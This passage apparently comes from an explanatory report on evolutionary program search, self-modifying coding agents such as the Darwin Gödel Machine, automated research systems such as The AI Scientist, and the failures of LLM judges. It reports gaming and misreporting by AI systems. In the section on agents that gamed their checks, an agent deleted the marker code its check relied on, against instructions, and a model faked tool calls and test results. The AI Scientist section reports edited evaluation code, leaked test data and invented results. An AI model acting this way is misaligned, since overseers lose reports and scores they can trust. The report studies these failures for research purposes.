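They also wrote theorems and analyses explaining why some of the constructions work, which a search for high scores alone doesn't provide.

AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres in 2025. By May 2026, agents on a public platform called EinsteinArena had reached 604 by borrowing from one another's submissions. This suggests that sharing work is useful, but it is unclear how much it helped, because the agents also had newer models and could start from AlphaEvolve's published results. Separating these causes would require running the same models in an ordinary evolutionary loop with the same budget.

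### How much search structure strong models need

To test the elaborate machinery, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, removed most of it: the islands, the selection among parents and the separate prompts for mutation and crossover. Their system keeps one running history. In each round, the model reads the task and its recent attempts, with their scores, running times and errors, and writes another program. From time to time, it condenses the history into short notes and keeps the best program so far.

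They compared this with FunSearch and two more complicated systems, EoH and ReEvo, using ten language models and up to 820 programs per run. The programs were rules for planning routes, either for one traveller visiting every city (TSP) or for a fleet of vehicles with limited capacity (CVRP). The table gives the gap between the resulting routes and reference solutions when GPT-5-mini, the strongest model tested, wrote the rules. The last two columns show how steeply performance rose with the language model's ability.

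| | TSP, 50 stops (gap, %) | TSP, 200 stops (gap, %) | CVRP, 50 stops (gap, %) | CVRP, 200 stops (gap, %) | Slope, TSP | Slope, CVRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReEvo | 7.98 | 12.10 | 0.49 | 4.38 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| EoH | 6.76 | 10.56 | 0.71 | 4.28 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| FunSearch | 5.50 | 10.35 | 1.04 | 4.46 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| SimpleEvol | 4.77 | 9.49 | 0.34 | 4.26 | 2.19 | 6.21 |

SimpleEvol had the smallest gap in every column, though the differences are tiny on the largest CVRP problems. Zhu and colleagues conclude that simpler systems make better use of stronger models. The slopes are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because performance is defined as one divided by the gap. If one system's gap is half of another's with every model, a better model shrinks both gaps by the same percentage, but the first system's slope is twice as steep. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect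 that SimpleEvol was better overall. Each result also averages only three runs, and GPT-5-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026.

SimpleEvol also relies on memory and selection. With the small model GPT-4.1-nano, removing the best program so far from the prompt raised the gap from 10.0% to 14.6% on TSP and from 3.1% to 11.5% on CVRP. Removing the notes also worsened results. Studies of other systems suggest that memory and selection matter there too. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) found that AlphaEvolve's method worked about as well when the prompt hid the programs' scores, but that performance collapsed when the prompt showed randomly chosen programs with their scores. The evaluator seems to help mainly by determining which programs the model reads. In *ContextEvolve* (2026), a search for faster systems code, removing the agent that summarises earlier programs lowered the final score by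 9.3% on average, almost to the level of a single answer.

A simple archive can be enough for steady progress. *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) kept only a table of the ten best programs and had an open model write new ones, edit old ones or combine them. The programs controlled simulated vehicles, robots and other simple machines. In four of six tasks, the final program did better than the first generation's winner on unseen episodes in all ten runs. In a fifth task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, the search scores rose but the final program did worse on unseen episodes in six of ten runs, possibly because it had adapted to the ten episodes used for selection. Farmer didn't compare the table with any other method, so the experiment shows that a simple search can work but doesn't show whether islands would help.

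Structure may be more valuable when it gives the model new information. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assigns a persistent agent to each island and lets it run experiments on a program before submitting the program for scoring. On two heuristic design tasks with three language models, the system produced better programs with these experiments than without them. It also matched the final quality of the version without experiments using far fewer evaluations, at a similar cost. Both versions had the same islands, so the experiments account for the gain.

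A strong model can produce a great deal of new mathematics without the archive, islands or graded score of a more elaborate search. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The results include proofs, which FunSearch could not produce.

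Search may still help. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, and nobody has reported how many more it would have solved in a loop, or how an evolutionary search with the same model and budget would compare. A reasoning model can also do a lot of searching within a single prompt, because it tries and rejects approaches before it answers. Proofs are unusual in that a model can, in principle, work them out entirely by reasoning. Reasoning can't replace measurements of how a scheduling rule performs on Google's real workloads, so the loop still has to run the program and feed back the result.

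## Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve can rewrite a scheduling rule thousands of times while its own code stays the same. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running software, can also edit its own code. Promptbreeder did something similar on a small scale when it evolved its mutation-prompts. Researchers hope that a better agent will also make better edits to itself, so that each improvement makes the next one easier.

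### The Gödel machine and STOP

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest version of this idea, the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine changes its code only after proving that the change increases its expected utility, a measure of how well it will achieve its goal on average. If the proof's assumptions hold, the machine cannot make a harmful change.

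Sakana AI, in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, considers it impractical to require a proof that each change helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that the effect of a seemingly helpful change, such as giving a coding agent a tool that runs tests, depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and that a tool built for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Such a proof would require predicting how a network with billions of weights will behave on tasks nobody has seen yet. It is far easier to run the changed agent on some tasks and count how many it solves, although this gives evidence rather than a guarantee.

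The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is itself a program, STOP also runs it on its own source code, while the language model's weights stay fixed. STOP scores each new improver on the quality of the programs it produces for a set of ordinary tasks, so it selects for skill at improving programs. Zhang and colleagues object that this score may not reflect the skills a system needs to modify itself.

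### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) gives a coding agent its own Python code to edit and tests the result, while the model's weights stay fixed. The first agent is deliberately simple, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. A program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed and the tests for that task. It then describes one general improvement in the form of a software issue.
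3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agent therefore carries out the change but doesn't come up with it. Zhang and colleagues used o1 for the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent make the diagnosis too.

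The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of an agent that solves 20% and also has none. Once the stronger agent has four working offspring, its weight drops to 0.1, only about twice the weaker one's. The agent cannot edit this formula or the archive.

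### Scores, costs and transfer

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that people have checked for solvability, the first agent solved 20.0% of tasks and the best solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The same agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so some of its apparent gain on those tasks came from selecting it on them. The SWE-bench score comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat high for the same reason.

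Many of the useful changes were ordinary engineering. Some let the agent's file tool show selected lines and replace an exact piece of text, so it no longer had to overwrite a whole file. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and use another model call to choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents.

The next table compares the full system with three simpler versions. The Polyglot scores are for the 50 search tasks.

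| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) | Offspring able to edit code, SWE-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| No archive, so the latest working agent edits itself | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |
| No self-modification, so the first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 | not reported |

Without the archive, one bad edit handicaps every later agent, and the Polyglot score did not improve. The full system's Polyglot result is repeatable, with three runs averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

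The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive and without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. All three ran for the same number of rounds, so the cheaper versions might have narrowed the performance gap with a larger budget, although the one without self-modification had mostly stopped improving early on.

Some of the changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5% and gaining little more than one point on Polyglot with the two Claude models.

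### Agents that gamed their checks

Zhang and colleagues also tried the DGM on a different problem, imitated tool calls. When its prompt became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its results, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the model's own text contained a marker, it was imitating a tool call. Each agent received a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks.

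One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Agents in its lineage had tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool calls from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because, despite an instruction not to change the markers, it had removed the code that wrote them, leaving none for the check to detect. The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agents, and such reward hacking was more frequent when the function was visible.

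In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised the tests. The agents could have done so, since o1 saw those tests when it suggested improvements. *Harmony Harness* (2026), however, reports that repeated runs of the DGM on a secure coding benchmark produced agents with the search tasks' mix of crashes hard-coded, which helps only on tasks with the same mix.

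Every generation of agents can exploit the same fixed check. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluators evolve along with the agents. Its developers call the work preliminary.

### Better at tasks or better at improving itself

The rise from 20% to 50% is evidence that the DGM produces agents that are better at coding. Zhang and colleagues also argue that such agents are better at improving themselves, because self-modification is a coding task. Better coding plausibly helps an agent carry out a change, but self-improvement also requires deciding what to change. In the DGM, o1 chose the changes throughout, using a fixed prompt.

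Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a direct way to test the claim, which they call a swap test. Let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver I works on agent s with a fixed budget. A later improver is better than an earlier one if

g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier)

for the same agent s. An experimenter would therefore give both improvers identical copies of one agent and the same budget, and then test the resulting agents on fresh tasks.

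An ordinary run cannot show whether a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the agent being improved changes too. Suppose any improver would add 10 points to agent A and 80 points to agent B. If the early improver works on A and the later one on B, the gain per round rises from 10 to 80 even though the improver is no better. A better improver can also produce a smaller gain because the agent is already close to a perfect score.

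A version of DGM in which the first agent makes every edit finished 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 10 points behind on Polyglot. This suggests that letting the editor change helps over a whole run, but the two runs soon contained different agents, so the comparison doesn't test different editors on the same agent.

The share of offspring that can still edit code is closer to a measure of editing skill. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. A better file tool could explain the difference, since replacing one line is less likely to break a program than rewriting the whole file. But the share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents did edit themselves, so self-modification alone was evidently not enough to raise it.

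Swap tests are rare in other work too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies, published up to October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks that were not used for selection, and 22% evaluated at least two repeats of the whole loop. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, but only four compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting points and with the same budget. A language model did much of the work of classifying the studies and made errors, though an independent reviewer checked all the comparisons of improvers.

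Researchers can also directly train and measure a model's skill at improving other models. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to other models' training. Its proposals produced larger average gains in real training runs than GPT-6 Sol's.

### SelfSearch: revising agents without task scores

If self-modification and ordinary coding need the same skills, practice at one should help with the other. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) tested this in *SelfSearch* with agents that never saw a benchmark task or score during the search. They adapted their starting agent from the DGM's, and like the DGM's, it could overwrite whole files but not edit parts of them.

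In each generation, an agent receives an editable copy of its code and the records of two earlier editing sessions, which contain the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the changes to the code. The agent looks for difficulties in these records and revises its code to prevent them. The revised copy then performs the next session. Two lines of agents run side by side and read each other's records. The "capability" line is told to add missing abilities, and the "adaptive" line is told to get better at changing its approach when something fails.

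Within three generations, both GPT lines had invented tools for line-by-line viewing and exact text replacement, similar to the DGM's. In the sixth generation, one line added a text search tool and the other added a tool for reading long session records. In the seventh, each copied the other's new tool.

Yang and colleagues used a stronger model from each family for the editing and a cheaper one for the benchmark tasks. After ten generations, the final agents scored as follows:

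| Tasks solved (%) | First agent | Capability line | Adaptive line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Verified | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek V4, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

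The search cost $6.52 with the GPT models and $4.03 with the DeepSeek models, not counting the final tests. Two searches guided by scores on ten SWE-bench tasks cost more and did about as well. This may reflect the small number of tasks more than the value of scores in general.

Yang and colleagues also had the first agent do all the editing, as in the DGM comparison. The two lines then averaged 83.8% on the 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks with DeepSeek, compared with 86.7% when the editor could change. With GPT, they averaged 74.6%, compared with 76.2%. These differences are between two and four tasks per agent, and each condition was searched only once, so they are weak evidence that the agents became better editors. Removing access to the earlier records had a similar effect.

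The record reader is a more concrete sign that the improvement process changed. The agents used it to study earlier editing sessions but never on benchmark tasks, so a benchmark score could not have shown directly whether it was useful.

### Organon: editing the search itself

The DGM's agents cannot change how the archive works or how the program picks parents. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made these parts editable too in Organon, an agent that runs a program search much like AlphaEvolve's. Organon chooses how many candidates to generate before it reviews its progress, and other agents write those candidates. At the review, it can continue as before, stop, or change its methods. It can rewrite the rules for choosing parents and survivors, its memory, its diagnostic tools and the instructions that guide its revisions. The official test and the total number of attempts stay fixed.

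For example, suppose Organon keeps developing one successful family of programs, but the gains are shrinking. It might write a tool that shows how many attempts each family has received and how much each has improved. It could then change the selection rule to favour neglected families. The population and its history survive each revision, and the agent can undo a revision that doesn't help.

Organon beat every competing search system on each of ten programming-contest problems. Its average score on hidden tests was 20.5% higher than that of EvoX, which also evolves its search strategy but only within a fixed set of components. Organon also produced the fastest code on three of four tasks to speed up programs for graphics chips.

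These results show that it finds good programs, but not whether that is due to better self-improvement or other advantages, because Organon and EvoX differ in more than one way. Comparing early and late revisions within a run would not settle this either, because the later version of the agent works with a better population and a longer history, a problem that a swap test avoids.

### Discouraging edits that fit only one benchmark

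A search that keeps testing agents on the same tasks may make edits that help only there. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tried to prevent this in a search that edits an agent's harness. The method limits how many separate edits a proposal may contain in round t of T:

limit = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

The limit starts near b_max, so early proposals can combine several changes, then falls towards b_min, which makes it easier to tell which change helped. Before any test, a language model rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. A new harness must not score below the best so far by more than the measured noise, and any gain must be large enough to justify the extra tokens it uses. The search marks parts that have stopped helping for deletion.

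Xia and colleagues evolved a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on legal tasks, then tested it on other legal tasks and on three different benchmarks of professional work.

| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Average on three other benchmarks | Million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Ordinary evolution | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
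| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Ordinary evolution gained more on the tasks used in its search, but almost none of this gain carried over to the other benchmarks. Xia and colleagues call their method recursive self-improvement, but their experiments measured only how well the edited harness performs tasks. The results are therefore evidence of better performance on new tasks, but they don't show whether the system became better at making further improvements.

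The table also shows why unused tasks from the same benchmark are a weak test. On the other legal tasks, the two methods differed by only 0.3 points. *Bad Genius* (2026) explains that tasks in a benchmark may share file names, folder layouts and forms of feedback, so a shortcut based on these raises the score on used and unused tasks alike. The DGM's transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot is therefore better evidence.

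Higher scores can also come from extra computation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared evolved harnesses with simple ways of using more computation on each task, such as making more attempts. With comparable budgets, evolution did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This result is relevant to the DGM because its agents learned to make several attempts and choose one. However, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar reasoning games, evolving a harness for each task beat the simpler search by 80%.

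### Evidence for accelerating gains

Self-improvement would accelerate only if each new improver were better than the last by a growing margin. A rising benchmark score cannot show this, but a series of swap tests could.

In their July 2026 survey, Chen, Wang and Qu found that nearly all the papers they collected were about improvement against a fixed, external standard, usually with people auditing the results. They conclude that the need for outside feedback, the risk of collapse and computing power still limit the open-ended form, in which a system also changes the standard. In a September 2026 survey, Wu, Xu and colleagues found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing new ones. But they write that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

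*Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, a review from November 2026, is more optimistic, arguing that systems such as the DGM can compound their gains over successive rounds by improving their own editing tools and selection methods. The DGM's scores did rise further when its editor could change, which is compatible with this claim but does not show that the improvements from one editor to the next grew larger.

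All three reviews depend on what researchers publish. Chen, Wang and Qu warn that outsiders know about the work inside leading AI companies only from what those companies release, and so probably don't know about the most advanced systems.

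## Research papers written and reviewed by models: The AI Scientist

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the whole research process, with language models doing the research, writing it up and judging the result. They attempted this even though a research paper has no complete test like the one available to a self-modifying coding agent, which can try out its new code on software issues with known solutions. A computer can confirm that an experiment ran and that an error rate fell, but not that the question was worth asking or that the explanation is right.

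The system, built by Sakana AI with university researchers, works on machine learning, where experiments take place entirely on a computer. The user supplies one or two sample ideas and a template, a small program that already runs, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare within minutes. One round has six steps:

1. A language model reads the template and the archive of earlier ideas, then proposes a new idea with a plan. It rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
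2. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, in up to ten rounds. The system discards the idea if it is too similar to existing work.
3. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments, revising the plan after each result. If a run crashes, Aider sees the error message and can try again up to four times.
4. Aider makes plots and notes, then fills in a conference paper template section by section. The model searches for papers to cite.
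5. A reviewer model scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection.
6. The idea and its review enter the archive, where they can inform the next idea.

In the published runs, Lu and colleagues did not fully close this loop. To save time, they generated new ideas without waiting for reviews of the earlier papers. This did not lower the average review score, so their experiments give no evidence that the reviews improved later research. They also found that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas.

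With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of four models, 146 of 154 ideas passed the novelty check and 83 became finished papers. Lu and colleagues put the cost at around $10 to $15 per paper, but their totals work out at about $9 per finished paper with Claude, $20 with GPT-4o and well under $1 with DeepSeek Coder. The Claude papers' average review scores in the three research areas ranged from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 10, compared with about 6 for a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

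### One paper from idea to flaws

One of those papers was about diffusion models, which turn random noise into data step by step. The data were points in a plane that formed simple shapes, such as a dinosaur or a pair of crescents, so that the experiments would need little computation. Claude proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for fine detail, with a learned weighting that changes as the noise disappears. It rated this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both novelty and feasibility.

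The code ran, and the new network did better on the dinosaur dataset, where the estimated mismatch between generated and real points fell 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. Lu and colleagues found that the paper's main results matched the experiment logs.

The explanation was less sound. The detail branch should have received an enlarged version of each point, but the code turned two coordinates into four numbers and then used only the first two. The branch therefore had no more detail to work with than the other one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network improved because its two branches could specialise in different inputs, which would call for different follow-up experiments. On the crescents, the mismatch rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper calls this a "3.3% improvement". It also names a graphics chip that the experiment did not use.

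The reviewer model gave the paper 5 out of 10 and recommended rejection. Its review listed the simple datasets, the large amount of computing required and the lack of theory as weaknesses, and included a question about how the enlargement affected the detail branch. The review did not mention the bug, which would have been hard to find from the text alone, or the false improvement, which was visible in the text.

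Even a measured improvement can be misleading, because Aider can edit the code that measures it. In some language-modelling experiments, the new code leaked later characters to the network that was supposed to predict them, so its error fell without any real progress. In others, the system changed the metric but compared the result with a baseline measured in the old way. AlphaEvolve avoids much of this problem because its models cannot edit the evaluator.

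### How well the reviewer agrees with people

The reviewer in the 2024 system is GPT-4o with the NeurIPS guidelines and one example review in its prompt. It writes five reviews of each paper, revising its assessment through five rounds of self-reflection, and another model call combines the reviews into a verdict. Each review costs 25 to 50 cents. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, another leading conference.

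The AI Scientist's automated reviewer had a reported balanced accuracy of 65%. This is the average of how often it accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. When NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2021, the corresponding figure for people was 66%. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a newer reviewer, based on o4-mini, with similar or slightly higher balanced accuracy.

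How well a reviewer works as a filter depends on the ratio between its acceptance rates for good and bad papers, which balanced accuracy doesn't show. The last column below applies each reviewer's rates to a pool in which people would accept 32% of papers, the acceptance rate at ICLR in 2025.

| Reviewer and papers | Accepts papers that people accepted (%) | Accepts papers that people rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Accepted papers that people would also accept (%) |
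|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48 | 17 | 66 | 57 |
| GPT-4o, ICLR 2022 | 61 | 31 | 65 | 48 |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83 | 45 | 69 | 46 |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2025 | 83 | 52 | 66 | 43 |

The models match human reviewers on balanced accuracy by accepting more papers, both good and bad. The newer model accepts about half of the papers that people rejected, so a system that kept whatever it approved would store a lot of weak work. The comparison is rough because the human and model figures come from different conferences. The human decisions used as the standard are also inconsistent, since the second committee accepted fewer than half of the papers that the first had accepted.

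All these tests used papers written by people. A reviewer may do worse on generated papers, which can look professional even when the experiment is broken.

### An independent test

For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o to study how to make recommender systems use less energy. They supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more.

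All 12 passed the novelty check. One was micro-batching, an established training technique. Another was a testing method, e-fold cross-validation, although Semantic Scholar listed papers that used exactly that name. Beel and colleagues attribute these mistakes to keyword matching without deeper reading of the literature.

Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In the e-fold experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. Another paper described its energy-saving method as successful because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, even though memory use had gone up.

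The reviewer model recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including four of the five that a conference had accepted. Different ways of reading the review probably explain why this seems inconsistent with the 65% balanced accuracy, which Lu and colleagues reached by counting a score of 6 or more as acceptance. When they used GPT-4o's accept-or-reject decision instead, it accepted only 24% of conference-accepted papers and 4% of the others. At those rates, it would accept one or two of Beel's ten papers.

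Each of the seven papers cost $6 and took about three and a half hours of human work. The test used one dataset and one template, and an undergraduate did the technical work, so the failure rates may not hold elsewhere. But Lu and colleagues had already reported similar kinds of failure in 2024, including faulty implementations and invented results, and advised readers to treat the system's papers as hints of promising ideas. Their *Nature* paper also lists naive ideas, incorrect code and inaccurate citations among the common problems. They expect better models to fix many of these, but warn that confidently stated errors could persist.

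### Version 2 and the workshop submission

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) needs no template and replaces the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree search. Each node in the tree is one version of an experiment, with its code, results and plots. A language model writes the code and the system runs it. If the code crashes, or if a model that can read images finds a problem with the plots, the system marks the node as buggy.

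The search sometimes picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise it extends a working node that a language model considers promising, based on its measurements, training curves and plots. The work passes through four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change one component at a time. After each stage, a language model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next. Executing the code provides an external check on whether it runs, but a model judges which results to pursue.

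Yamada and colleagues tested the system's papers on human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative and unexpected results in deep learning. The researchers chose three of about 40 ideas the system generated, then chose the best manuscript from several runs of each. Nobody edited the text or code. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones.

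One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in roughly the top 45% of the 43 submissions. The organisers would probably have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as arranged beforehand, because the field had not yet agreed on how to handle AI-generated research. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

The generated manuscript did pass blind review, but the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so about two of three ordinary papers would get in. People had also removed weaker candidates at two points, and Yamada and colleagues do not report how many manuscripts they discarded. They were testing whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

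The successful paper tested whether a network would handle new combinations of familiar parts better if training discouraged large changes between its successive internal representations. The method did not help on arithmetic expressions. Reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted a better reason for expecting the method to work. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. A network can answer the overlapping questions from memory, so the test is a poor measure of how it handles new combinations. They still thought the paper was good enough for a workshop, though none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

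### Comparing papers with their code

An evaluator that reads the code and logs as well as the paper has evidence that an ordinary reviewer lacks, so it can catch more of these faults, though it is still a judge. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives a language model the paper, code, logs and original task, and has it look for leaks between training and test data and for selective reporting of favourable metrics.

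*ScientistOne* (2026), which presents a competing system, includes an audit of papers from version 2. All 159 references were real, because version 2 takes them from a database. However, only five of 15 papers described methods that matched their code. Part of the mismatch arose because version 2 stores the final method in the same files as the code for tuning it.

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), also about a competing system, describes a mismatch that is harder to excuse. A version 2 paper reported using two established particle-physics programs, but its code had fitted a simple formula to data that the code itself had generated. Both audits come from developers with an interest in the comparison, but anyone with the files can check this kind of discrepancy.

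Newer models should make fewer coding errors than the 2024 and 2025 models behind these results. The *Nature* paper reports that review scores rose with newer models and longer searches, although those scores come from the developers' own reviewer. Even when an experiment has no errors, someone has to judge whether its result matters. In mathematics, for example, a proof checker can settle whether a theorem is true, but people still have to decide whether it is interesting.

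### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

When papers take little effort to write, more of the work falls to the people who assess them. Researchers in many fields post their papers on the preprint server arXiv before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that arXiv may suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked model output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Because the rule covers errors that anyone can verify, it does not apply to a paper with real references and working code that adds almost nothing to its field.

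On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) explains the decision in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few submitters who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions then rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice for authors who use AI. He attributes the growth partly to AI tools in general, which include far more than systems that write whole papers.

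Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have, and points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit their papers.

Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that The AI Scientist could produce hundreds of papers in a week, and warned that this could overwhelm reviewers. Someone who runs the system today can submit only two papers a month to arXiv, so they have to choose which are worth sending. Because of this limit, moderators don't have to decide which papers a model wrote or which ones matter.

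## How judges fail when their scores are used again and again

The AI Scientist's reviewer gives each paper one verdict, so a mistake affects one paper. An evolutionary search may use its judge thousands of times and keep only the highest scorers. A mistake too rare to matter when reviewing papers can then determine the result of the search.

### Picking a winner from many candidates

Suppose a judge is nearly perfect, but one output in 1,000 fools it completely and scores higher than any sound output. If a program generates N outputs and keeps the one with the top score, the chance that the winner is a false one is

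1 − 0.999^N

If one output in 1,000 fools the judge, the chance that at least one candidate does so is about 1% with 10 candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. Testing the judge on 100 random outputs would probably not reveal the problem, because about nine in ten such samples contain no output that fools it.

Unlike in the first section's filter, which submitted a random accepted answer, every extra sample here makes a false winner more likely.

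Not every error has this effect. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Selecting the best of N outputs can make any given output at most N times as likely, but training has no such limit and can make an output common even if the original model would almost never have written it.

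In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the effect of having a model select among its own solutions to programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without running the code. With one program per problem, it accepted about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed hidden tests. When it picked the one it judged best out of 16, it accepted about 88% of its picks, but only 29% passed.

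A judge can also do well on the usual accuracy check and still be poor at picking the best answer. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which developers often consider good enough. But picking the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

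Much of the correlation arose because all the models did better on the same prompts. That doesn't help when choosing among answers to a single prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time.

### Preference for text by the same model

When one model both writes and judges, it may favour its own text. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) called this self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Using news summaries, they linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own writing, though they noted that a model could prefer its own text without recognising it. A preference alone doesn't prove bias, since a strong model's answers may be better.

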